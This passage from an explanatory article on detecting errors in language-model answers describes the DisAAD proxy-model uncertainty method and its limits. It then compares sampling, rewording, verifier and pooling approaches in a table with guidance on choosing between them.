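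1. The builder sends the target model a varied set of prompts, several times each, and keeps the responses to each prompt that agree most with one another.
2. The small model, or proxy, learns to predict these responses token by token. At the same time, another model, the discriminator, learns to tell the proxy's responses from the target model's, and the proxy learns to fool it.
3. When a user asks a question, the target model answers once. The proxy reads the question and the answer, and computes how plausible each token is.

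The score uses the proxy's logits, the raw numbers that a model turns into token probabilities. For each position in the answer, DisAAD takes the K highest logits, replaces negative ones with zero, and treats the results α₁ to α_K as amounts of evidence. It then computes two kinds of uncertainty. One measures how evenly the evidence is spread over the possible tokens. The other measures how little evidence there is in total:

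lack of evidence = K ÷ Σ(αₖ + 1)

With evidence of 20, 5 and 5 for three tokens, this is 3/33, or 0.09. With 2, 0.5 and 0.5, the proportions are the same but the result is 0.5. DisAAD multiplies the two uncertainties at each position and averages the product over the most uncertain tokens.

Cui and colleagues tested the method on biomedical questions, trivia and common misconceptions. They report that it beat the strongest black-box alternatives by 18.2% in AUROC on average, and that a proxy with 1% of the target model's parameters can be enough.

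The method may miss errors that the target model repeats, and an average over all errors doesn't show whether it does. Training keeps the responses that agree most, so when the target model repeats a mistake on a training prompt, the proxy learns it too. On new questions, the proxy may reveal a repeated error by having little evidence for it. But a small model also lacks much of the target model's knowledge, so it may have little evidence for a correct answer. Multiplying the two uncertainties can also hide a lack of evidence, because the product is close to zero when almost all the evidence is on one token, even if there is little evidence in total.

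The proxy imitates one version of the target model. If the provider replaces that model, the builder has to collect new responses and retrain the proxy.

### Choosing between the options

The table compares the methods at the settings described above. The costs are for each new question and leave out the main answer.

| Method | Cost per question | Access needed | Errors it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
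| More samples of the same question | 10 target samples | Target model's text | Errors that vary between samples |
| Rewordings (SAC3) | 10 target samples and about 21 calls to write, check and compare | Target model's text | Also errors that depend on the wording |
| Answering with doubt | 1 target answer and an entailment check | Target model's text, and control over how its answer begins | Errors that change with the prompt |
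| Verifier for every question | 10 target and 10 verifier samples | Text from both models | Also repeated errors that the verifier doesn't share |
| Verifier for 30% of questions | 10 target samples and 3 verifier samples on average | Text from both models, and labelled answers for the thresholds | The same, but only for questions that reach the verifier |
| Pooled samples | About 40 samples, divided among the models | Text from every model | Repeated errors that most of the team doesn't share |
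| DisAAD | One pass through a small model | Many target responses for training, and an open model to train | Not established for repeated errors |

Pooling is the only one of these methods that also changes the answer the user receives. It suits a builder who can choose the models, but not someone who has to check a given product's answers.

A builder can compare reworded questions with a verifier model on a labelled set of right and wrong answers whose samples all agree. A score based only on whether the samples agree has an AUROC of exactly 50 on this set, because every answer gets the same score. If two or three rewordings raise the AUROC well above 50, the builder may not need a verifier. If it stays near 50, the errors don't depend on the wording, and a verifier from a different model family is the better option to try next.
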